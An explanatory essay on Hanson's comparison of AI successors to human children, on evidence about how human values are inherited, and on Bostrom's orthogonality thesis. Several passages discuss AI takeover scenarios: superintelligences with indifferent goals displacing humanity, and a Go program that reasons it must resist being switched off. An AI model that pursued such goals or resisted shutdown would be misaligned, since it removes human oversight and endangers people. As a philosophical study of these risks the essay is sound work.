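# AI successors and human children: is a change of values between generations a fair comparison?

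## What does it mean to call AI successors our children, and who says so?

AI successors are artificial minds that come after people and may take over most decisions about the future. The generational comparison is the claim that conflict between people and these successors is the same kind of conflict as that between older and younger human generations. The economist Robin Hanson made this claim in 2012, in a journal symposium on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers.

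The claim matters because most people expect their grandchildren to run the world one day and to care about things that puzzle or annoy their elders, and hardly anyone thinks this should be prevented. If AI successors stand in the same relation to people, the fear that they will have the wrong values starts to look like the complaint of every ageing generation. "Values" here means what an agent cares about for its own sake, so someone who saves money to travel values the travel rather than the money. Critics of the comparison answer with disanalogies, which are differences between two cases that weaken a conclusion about one based on the other.

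The idea of machines as offspring is older than this exchange. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and adopted the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for the intelligent machines of the future. He was writing about people who replace their own brains part by part until they become machines, so the children he describes are partly the same people as their parents. The idea still has followers. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens at a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their minds to computers instead.

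Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, applies the word "children" to machines that people design from scratch. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of a 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Sutton calls AIs analogous to children and asks whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who misbehaves. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud, or as something alien and be horrified. Patel replied that the choice settles little, because Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Patel has a point, since calling AIs children settles nothing until someone says what follows from it. Hanson did say what follows, in reply to a particular argument.

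### The argument Hanson was answering

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better still, which can do the same in turn, and the result is an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers defined three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

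1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ within a few centuries. Each step of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, a lack of interest, or active prevention.

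For the first premise, Chalmers argued mainly that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. For the second, he argued that people will probably be able to extend whatever method produces AI a little further. He based the third on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he thought that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis.

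In the later part of the 2010 paper that concerns children, Chalmers reasoned that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what AI++ values. If a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values, "we can expect disaster (relative to our values)". Those values need not be malicious. If a system prizes scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive beside it in the long run. Even if a system values human life, but only as one instance of conscious or intelligent life, it is unclear whether humans would survive.

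The words in brackets reflect Chalmers's distinction between two questions about the future: how good it will be for me and those I care about, and how good it is from a neutral standpoint. He thought replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad by the first measure, though there is a case that it would be good by the second, at least if the worth of a life depends on intelligence and complexity. His "disaster" is therefore a disaster as people now would judge it, and older generations have always judged younger ones in the same way.

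### Hanson's reply

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the idea for the symposium at a party that ended a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. He adds that the commentaries filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers counted 26 contributions and judged that about four endorsed outright the idea that an intelligence explosion is coming, while about seven rejected it. He classed Hanson and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz as the three mild sceptics.

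Hanson, the "mild sceptic", still expected superintelligence, but he thought ordinary growth would produce it. By his figures, the human population doubled about every hundred thousand years while people foraged and about every thousand years while they farmed, and the world economy doubled about every fifteen years over the last century of industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to a few months. He argued that a few centuries of this could carry civilisation past the human-to-mouse mark with no special theory of intelligence explosions. Chalmers replied that the historical rise in IQ scores, at three points a decade, would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough to reach AI+ but no further, and that Hanson had offered no argument for the enormous speed-up required. The two earlier jumps were an argument of sorts, though they are weak evidence for a third. The disagreement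 matters little for the comparison with children, since both men expected people to end up living beside minds far more capable than their own.

Hanson wrote his argument about conflict as running prose. In steps, it comes to this:

1. Loosely speaking, whatever originates from people, and takes its form and details from them, is their descendant.
2. Future superintelligences, whatever their mixture of biology and machinery, will take much of their design and content from people. They will therefore be descendants, and less capable beings will be older generations living alongside them.
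3. Generations commonly come into conflict in two ways: over resources, while their lives overlap, and over how later generations will behave.
4. Each of Chalmers' worries about superintelligence is a case of one or the other.
5. Chalmers gives no reason to think that superintelligence makes these conflicts different in any interesting way.

The conclusion is that conflict between people and superintelligent machines is ordinary generational conflict, and that the natural remedies to consider are the methods we already use to manage it.

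The definition of "descendant" is broad enough to include a legal code or a business firm, and a firm that meets it won't necessarily care about its founders. We therefore can't infer from the definition alone what AI successors will care about, so the argument depends on the last two premises. The fifth premise is a challenge to produce a difference that matters, and it holds only until someone produces one.

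The conflict over resources arises because every generation is weak at some point. Infants are at the mercy of their elders, and the old come to depend on the young, partly because their own abilities decline and partly because later generations tend to be more capable. Hanson noted that people have killed infants and the elderly in severe shortages, and wrote that, in the extreme, a new generation might exterminate an old one. Evolved sympathy for vulnerable kin prevents some of this. In market economies, people can also save money during their productive years. In rich countries, strangers mostly honour the claim to those savings decades later, though fraud, taxes and inflation reduce their value.

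The conflict over behaviour is about loyalty. Older people want younger ones to remember them and stay loyal to their clan, religion, nation and customs. The young drift away from these or adapt to new circumstances, and most people of a few centuries ago would probably dislike many of the changes since. While both generations are alive, they can bargain over loyalty much as they bargain over money. The dead can influence the young only through arrangements they made beforehand. Indoctrination can wear off quickly. Conditional bequests are more promising because money grows. At 5 percent a year, 1,000 dollars becomes about 131,500 dollars in a century, which would buy a good deal of loyalty. But Hanson noted that the law enforces few such conditions, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control the future.

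Chalmers' worries fit fairly easily into these two categories. He warned that people and machines could compete over things that both value. He also listed four possible places for people in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He preferred integration. Hanson, somewhat rudely, read all this as an older generation asking for good treatment while generations overlap. In his reading, isolation is like living in a retirement community, inferiority is like living among more capable juniors, and Chalmers wants his own generation to have the highest capacity of any alive. On this view, the worry about wrong values is the old wish that the young should keep their elders' loyalties.

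Hanson treats conflict over survival and conflict over values as separate kinds, whereas for Chalmers the conflict over values leads to the one over survival. Because the science-loving machine does not care about people, they cannot expect to survive. By contrast, when human grandchildren abandon their grandparents' religion, the grandparents lose something they cherished, but the family goes on.

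### The remedy, and how the comparison grew

Hanson proposed handling both conflicts by contract. *Chalmers Reply #2*, his blog post announcing the paper, restates the proposal as "strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts". Under a retirement contract, people save now for a time when successors do nearly everything better than they can. Under a bequest contract, they pay successors to preserve particular loyalties. Hanson argued that successors would comply because they would need contracts among themselves. If simple and consistent enforcement has become deeply rooted in legal practice, breaking it in one place risks undoing it elsewhere, and larger social orders depend on it. He thought relying on contracts would be easier and safer than the ideal that attracted Chalmers, in which AI systems have provably benign values and can create only systems that also have them.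 In Hanson's view, even attempting that would take very strict control and regimentation. Awret describes the contracts as binding AI++ to upload people, but Hanson's paper contains nothing that specific. Chalmers replied that the gap in power between people and AI+ spoils the comparison.

Before Hanson wrote about robots in terms of generations, he compared them to foreigners in an April 2010 blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He gave three standard reasons people fear foreigners, which are that they are strange, that they may get rich and outbid you, and that they may make war or steal. He thought that only the fear of strangers has much to do with different values, and that trade, law and treaties have made that fear largely obsolete. Shared values can even make matters worse, because two groups that both want houses with a sea view will bid against each other, while a group that prefers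 mountains will leave those houses alone. He advised letting people and robots live intermingled, with the same institutions keeping the peace within each group and between the two.

The 2012 paper keeps much of this advice but compares AIs to our children instead of to foreigners. That makes the advice easier to accept, since people mind less when their children outdo them, but it adds no evidence that the advice would work. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post critical of Hanson, quotes a 2023 essay in which he drops "loosely speaking" and calls human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He also argues there that natural selection favours instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones, so fighting them for their strangeness would be a huge evolutionary mistake. In 2012 Hanson had claimed only that the conflict is a familiar one, but in the essay he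 also tells the older generation which side to take, and the loose definition of "descendant" cannot support that.

### What would break the comparison

Hanson asked for differences that would change the nature of the conflict, and he named some candidates himself. Longer lives or faster growth could put more generations on Earth at once, with wider gaps in capacity between them. By his growth figures, an economy that doubled every two months would double six times in a year, as many times as it would in ninety years at the industrial rate. Minds built a year apart might then differ, at least in economic means, as much as people today differ from their great-grandparents.

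His other candidates might have the opposite effect. Copying minds directly, instead of growing each one from infancy, might keep a new generation's values closer to the old one's. Writing values into a mind in an explicit, readable form might make indoctrination easier and more reliable. Either would bring successors closer in values to their makers than children are to their parents, since parents can't copy an adult mind into a child or read a list of the child's values.

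Whether successors will have these advantages depends on how people build them. Chalmers expected emulated or enhanced human brains to share the basic values of their human sources. He also thought that someone who programs a system directly might control its values through its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Learning and artificial evolution give designers less control, because they choose the starting point, the procedure and the rewards but not the result. Today's large language models are products of learning, so neither of Hanson's reassuring differences fully applies to them.

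Critics of the comparison rely on four differences: shared nature, the range of possible goals, pace, and power. To defeat Hanson's conclusion, a difference must either be one of kind, with no counterpart between human generations, or be so large in degree that the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a pension that loses 2 percent a year to inflation and one that loses everything in a week differ only in degree, but the two pensioners would need different advice.

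Critics who appeal to shared nature have to show that evolved inheritance, and not only upbringing, keeps children's values near their parents', and that nothing has the same effect on AI systems. Those who say that a machine could have any goal at all must also explain why the machines people actually build would have goals far outside the human range, because a bare possibility is weak evidence about what will happen. Critics who object to the pace of change need to explain why a change that people could live with over three centuries would be a disaster over three years. Power is the hardest of the four to call new, since Hanson had already granted that old people bargain from weakness. Critics who object on grounds of power therefore have to show that people facing AI++ would have almost nothing to bargain with, or no law that the AI systems had any reason to obey.

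## What keeps human children's values close to their parents'?

A baby adopted from the other side of the world grows up with its new family's language and often its religion. Whichever family raises it, it will almost certainly love some people more than others and resent being cheated. Critics of the generational comparison think these shared feelings make it fairly safe to leave the world to one's grandchildren, who may hold strange opinions but will have the same kind of mind. AI successors do not have human ancestry, whatever they may learn from human writing.

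In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known form of the argument that sexual reproduction prevents humans from having fundamentally different mental machinery. Tooby and Cosmides had already used the same reasoning in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) to explain why people appear to share one human nature even though each person is genetically unique.

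### Why complex machinery has to be universal

A complex adaptation is a biological trait, such as an eye or an emotion, that needs many genes working together. Natural selection has to assemble it one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only when gene A is present, B gives its carriers no reliable advantage until almost everyone has A. So A spreads first, then B, then a gene C that depends on both. By the time dozens of genes support the adaptation, every member of the species has some version of it, except those in whom a single mutation has broken it.

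Yudkowsky's example uses six genes that are useless separately, each carried by a tenth of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Even when nine in ten people carry each gene, only 53 percent have all six, and each gene must reach 99 percent of the population before 94 percent do. Someone who has all six can't pass on the set, because each child inherits, on average, only half of it from that parent.

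Variation in single genes can still make some people taller, calmer or better at arithmetic than others. Yudkowsky compared this to birds, which all have wings, though some have smoother feathers than others. He made one exception for males and females, who can differ in complex ways, including emotionally, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

Readers of the essay proposed more exceptions. One pointed out that B can spread while only 20 percent of the population has A, provided B does no harm without it. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but still present. Another mentioned the giant cuttlefish, in which two complex designs persist among the males, some of whom pass as females. The usual answer is that every member of such a species carries the genes for both designs and some switch determines which one develops, much as a man carries the genes for building a uterus.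 If so, the genes are still universal, but one genome can produce quite different creatures in different circumstances.

Differences of degree are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about values. A commenter gave pity as an example. Everyone may have the machinery for it, but the amount of pity varies greatly from person to person, and psychopaths seem to have none. The commenter concluded that psychological unity gives us no information. That goes too far, because we can still predict that no tribe consists of people without pity. But two societies with the same machinery will behave very differently if people in one usually put honour before pity and people in the other usually do the reverse.

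The argument also doesn't cover culture. When a reader asked whether it holds for ideas as well, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artifact at once. A religion or a legal code can therefore change without something like gene A having to spread first. Human nature also allows every moral view that people actually hold, including that of the Nazis in Patel's reply to Sutton, who had the full set of human emotions.

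If the argument is right, children share their basic emotional makeup with strangers about as much as with their parents. This shared makeup limits how far any generation can stray from the human range of values, but that range might be wide, and we need evidence about real societies to judge how wide.

### Moral rules in many societies

Yudkowsky illustrated the shared machinery with the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes jokes, promises, marriage rituals and sexual jealousy. The list is weaker support than it looks because Brown's book offers no data for it, as Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) noted in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They set out to collect data on morality, starting from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. This theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: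 helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

To test this, they took a sample of 60 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent the range of human cultures, each described in at least 1,200 pages. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and marked every place where a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 places they marked, 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

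The 961 approvals are less impressive than they look, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was coded as approval. Ethnographers also tend to write down what people praise. Still, an anthropologist would surely have reported a society that despised helping relatives, and there was none among the 60.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies, using software to count morally loaded words such as "clan", "gallant" or "free riders". They compared the results with those from the earlier reading by hand. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

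| Value | Curry and colleagues: read by hand, 60 societies | Alfano and colleagues: word count, same 60 | Alfano and colleagues: word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

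The word count is crude. Among the paragraphs that people had already read, it flagged 579 as being about family values, of which 469 were false alarms. The readers had found 138. Still, it suggests that the other 196 societies are not wildly different from the first 60. Spot checks of the texts turned up more awkward cases. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun families encouraged their children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues read most of these cases as one value overriding another, with courage outranking property. That is plausible for the cattle raiders but doesn't fit the !Kung very well, and a theory that can explain every exception as a conflict between rules becomes hard to refute.

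Fairness has the lowest figures partly because Curry and colleagues defined it narrowly, as dividing a resource that people would otherwise fight over. They found plenty of praise for sharing but often couldn't tell whether people meant sharing with relatives, friends or everyone. Their list may also be incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom noted that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little to do with cooperation. He added that hitting someone without permission seems to be wrong in any community.

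The most important gap here is how people rank their values. Curry and colleagues could record whether a value was present, but not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values clashed. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to the wish to keep the group together in others. Two societies could therefore agree on all seven rules but rank them so differently that each would have good reason to fear being ruled by the other.

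Surveys of living people have found similar results. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The qualitative pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, reviewed the wider literature and attributed the differences to history, religion, ecology and institutions such as kinship structures and markets.

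### Twins, parents and children

Parents and children resemble each other in their attitudes, but Pete Hatemi of Penn State University disputes that this shows parents teach their values. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, he objects that researchers have simply treated the correlation as evidence that something passed from parent to child. Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt (2024) note that part of the correlation is genetic.

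Comparing twins can help separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. In an invented example, identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.3. The simplest method doubles the gap of 0.2 and attributes 40 percent of the variation between people to genes. Because identical twins share both genes and home, the method attributes another 50 percent, the amount by which their correlation falls short of 1, to experiences they don't share or to measurement error. It attributes the remaining 10 percent to the shared environment. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the attitude, an assumption that is open to doubt.

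*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of the twin studies of values, reports that the environment family members share generally had weaker effects, while experiences outside it contributed to every value. This counts against the idea that upbringing alone keeps children's values close to their parents', because siblings raised together should then resemble each other well beyond what their genes explain.

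Change over a lifetime has different causes. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) attributes changes in people's ideology to their environment. On social questions, only the environment that twins share mattered, while on economic questions their separate experiences mattered too. According to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, genes affect where people start but don't seem to affect how their views change afterwards. The "shared" environment in such studies includes more than the home, because twins are the same age, often have the same teachers and friends, and live through the same events.

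Twin studies measure what makes people in one population differ from each other, so their genetic percentages can't be added up to measure the strength of human nature. A trait that everyone has, such as the capacity for pity, leaves no differences to explain, so these studies can't detect it. They also can't detect a change that affects everyone equally. If a whole country turned against some practice in a single year, the correlations between twins could stay the same. A genetic tendency might make a woman more traditional than most of her neighbours, as her grandmother was, even though she holds opinions that would have shocked everyone in her grandmother's village.

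### Two accounts of what people inherit

Hanson answers that genes are only the oldest part of what children inherit. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog they then shared, during a debate about how fast AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson's post "Two Visions Of Heritage" describes what people inherit from the past as a pile of accumulated innovations. The pile includes the design of cells, bodies and human minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. It also implicitly contains values and beliefs. The older layers grow more slowly, so people switch to newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought the next switch might come within a century, when people begin to live as "ems", computer emulations of human brains, and depend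 far less on biology. As the pile grows, he wrote, "our beliefs and values should continue to change".

On this account, culture should matter more, and DNA less, as history goes on. Hanson still gives genes a role, and has since written on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that most people take on the values of their local culture and mix them with their genetic personality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that culture can do a lot to shape a child's values. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he considers a parent who wonders whether to teach a child to share, and who worries that the child might, deep down, be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. Carlsmith thinks the question may have no answer, since a young child is "somewhere in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent". The parent can't simply respect the child's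 values, because the teaching partly creates them.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's post by asking what the future would contain that Hanson considers good if values keep changing and hardly anyone then shares his. He also asked for an example of a change that might happen, and one that Hanson would regard as a disaster. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be. As an example of a change, he said that ems might be only mildly upset at death when many recent copies of them were still alive, which didn't seem terrible to him.

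Hanson chose an easy case, because an em with fifty living copies loses less by dying than a person with none. Its calm may come from the same wish to go on living, applied to new facts. Hanson didn't name a change that he would call a disaster, so the exchange didn't include a case that would separate the two views, in which people come to care about different things even when they agree on the facts.

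### What changed when people turned against slavery?

Free people in many societies once took slavery for granted, and almost nobody defends it now. In another post from the same debate, about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, Yudkowsky wrote that slavery was once "part of the plan" and that its rejection was a psychological shift, not just a rise in living standards. If human psychology is the same everywhere, we should ask what shifted.

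The rejection of slavery may have required a change only in beliefs, not in underlying values. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master, and defenders of the Atlantic slave trade made similar claims about Africans. Anyone who believed this could own slaves and think himself fair. Abolitionists could appeal to feelings people already had. Their best-known emblem, which the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced in 1787, shows a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" and appeals to concern for kin, one of the oldest human feelings.

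The seven rules were also compatible with slavery. Curry and colleagues defined respect for property to include not stealing "from your group at least", and they noted that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted 20 million pounds in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had owned. Everyone involved could claim to respect property while disagreeing about whether a human being could be property, because the rule doesn't specify what can be owned.

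But false beliefs can't be the whole explanation. The *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century Roman legal textbook, defines slavery as contrary to nature, then sets out the law of slaves anyway. Romans enslaved prisoners of war from peoples much like themselves without needing a theory of natural inferiority. They knew that slaves were people who suffered, but gave that suffering little weight. Someone who begins to care about the freedom of strangers for its own sake has acquired a new value, not merely corrected a mistake.

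So Hanson is right that values changed, and Yudkowsky can fairly say that the new ones grew out of concerns people already had. The case gives somewhat more support to Hanson, because the change in whose interests count made the difference between owning a person and not owning one. Enslaved people's values didn't have to change for them to object to their own enslavement, and many rebelled. Some of the disagreement that looks like a gap between generations existed within each generation, between people who had a say and people who didn't.

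### How tight the constraint is

The evidence for a shared nature is strongest for concern for kin and for reciprocity, which appear nearly everywhere anyone has looked and which we would expect from evolutionary theory. Some sense of fairness is probably just as widespread, though the surveys measured it badly. Shared nature has a much weaker influence on how people rank these concerns and on who benefits from them, and a weaker one still on particular norms about property, sex, religion or obedience. On those matters, children's values stay close to their parents' mostly because they live in the same culture at nearly the same time.

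Evolved nature has one advantage over culture as an anchor, because it doesn't depend on each generation teaching it to the next. If parents raised their children to despise pity, their grandchildren would still start life with the capacity for it, so cultural drift can't accumulate in that part of the mind, at least until people begin to edit genes or leave biology behind. Hanson's pile of innovations has no such fixed starting point. Critics of his comparison can fairly point to this difference between human descendants and minds that people build. But while evolved nature ensures that every generation has certain concerns, those concerns don't guarantee decent treatment for everyone, since slave-owning societies had them for thousands of years.

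## Can a superintelligence have any goal at all?

A machine could lack the capacity for pity that almost every child is born with. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined artificial minds whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. Final goals are values, so such a mind would care about nothing else. If AI successors could turn out like this, it seems odd to compare them to children.

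Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, an agent can sit at almost any point on it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include skill at choosing good ends.

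The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" matter more, because Bostrom explained in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

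Nick Bostrom compared the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill to show how narrow our experience of minds is. The two seem to have had little in common, but their brains were nearly identical, and they were close neighbours among all possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

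### Why a planner can serve any goal

One argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. For example, what someone does after learning that a mushroom is poisonous depends on whether she wants to stay alive or to poison someone else. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring any particular goal.

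Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs inclined it to do. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate, or so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be extremely good at planning.

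The other main argument describes how to build such a mind. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and we wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. The planning involves only factual questions. For each possible plan π, we estimate the expected number of paperclips, E[U | π], where U is the number that exist at the end, and we choose the plan with the highest estimate. A machine could run the same search without being paid. If U counted hospital beds instead, the search method could stay the same.

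Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that an agent with a given goal exists somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal is no harder for it than for someone paid to do so. Neither form covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or implies that every design suits every goal.

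In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are physically possible. He also argues that people who can build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build, directly or indirectly. These claims are easiest to believe of a program that stores its goal in one place, where a programmer can replace it.

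### Hume, Kant and the "morality explosion"

In 2010 Chalmers noted that his own discussion of machine values mostly took Hume's side, and he contrasted it with the view of Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent beings are also more rational, then an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion". AI++ would be supermoral as well as superintelligent, and presumably kind to us. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that many people already assume something like this about AI without saying so.

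Chalmers pointed out that this would also make it harder for people to choose their successors' values, because a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. People would be like parents whose daughter reasons better than they do. The parents might dislike her conclusions, but they could hardly call them a disaster if she was right.

Chalmers saw several ways for the hope that intelligence leads to morality to fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's "rationality" might include morality, in which case an intelligent machine could lack it. And intelligence might limit which values a mind can have without making them more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. If Hume is right, nobody can count on a badly designed successor to correct itself, so its makers have to give it good values.

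In a footnote he added that machines can certainly keep their goals separate from their reasoning, at least in limited systems, but that it isn't obvious that all AIs will work that way, that people do, or that this is an effective route to AI. Current practice supports his doubt, since the companies that build today's language models don't start by writing down a utility function.

### Two kinds of intelligence?

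The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is best known as a premise in an argument that AI could cause human extinction. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, an AI's ability to find means to an end that someone has given it.

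A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it can reason only about the game. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the wider world and work out that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to do this should also be able to ask whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual story, a vastly improved Go program can work out that killing all humans would help it win, but can't think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

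In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the program can consider whether another goal would be better, but its only standard for "better" is the number of games it wins. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die.

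There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI demands that a paperclip maximiser change its goal to preserving ecosystems. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes moral reasoning from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. This seems to me the right answer to the charge of arbitrariness, with one reservation. People do sometimes give up their deepest goals after thinking about them, and it would be strange if greater intelligence removed that ability.

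According to Häggström, people change their final goals because they don't know clearly what those goals are, so they try out different ones and are easily swayed. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as breathing and eating, which nobody revises. But some hunger strikers starve to death for a cause, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Dung also suggests that goals and intelligence may be independent in machines even if they aren't in people. These replies are enough to save the thesis, which requires only one possible machine that keeps its goal. They don't show that the machines people build will know their own goals any better than we know ours.

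### Would moral truths change a machine's mind?

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. This requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them moves it to act. Häggström calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three hold, the paperclip maximiser will give up paperclips, and Häggström concedes that his defence of stable goals then fails. He also admits that the defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind.

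In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that judging that you ought to do something involves being motivated to do it. The hope depends on both views, and Dung notes that realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

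He argues that even strong internalism would be little comfort. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, but describing it that way wouldn't prevent the deaths.

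The philosopher Peter Railton's argument, which Dung also discusses, is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds learn. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, removing a machine's moral sense might damage its ability to solve problems. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could then be very likely, though not certain, to be moral, and that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as strictly stated.

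Moral truth might not favour humans. Häggström recalls a scenario Bostrom considered, in which pleasure is the only good and a perfectly moral superintelligence might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

### From possible goals to probable ones

The possibility of a paperclip maximiser is no more an objection to Hanson's comparison than the possibility of raising a murderer is to having children. In both cases we need to know how likely the bad outcome is.

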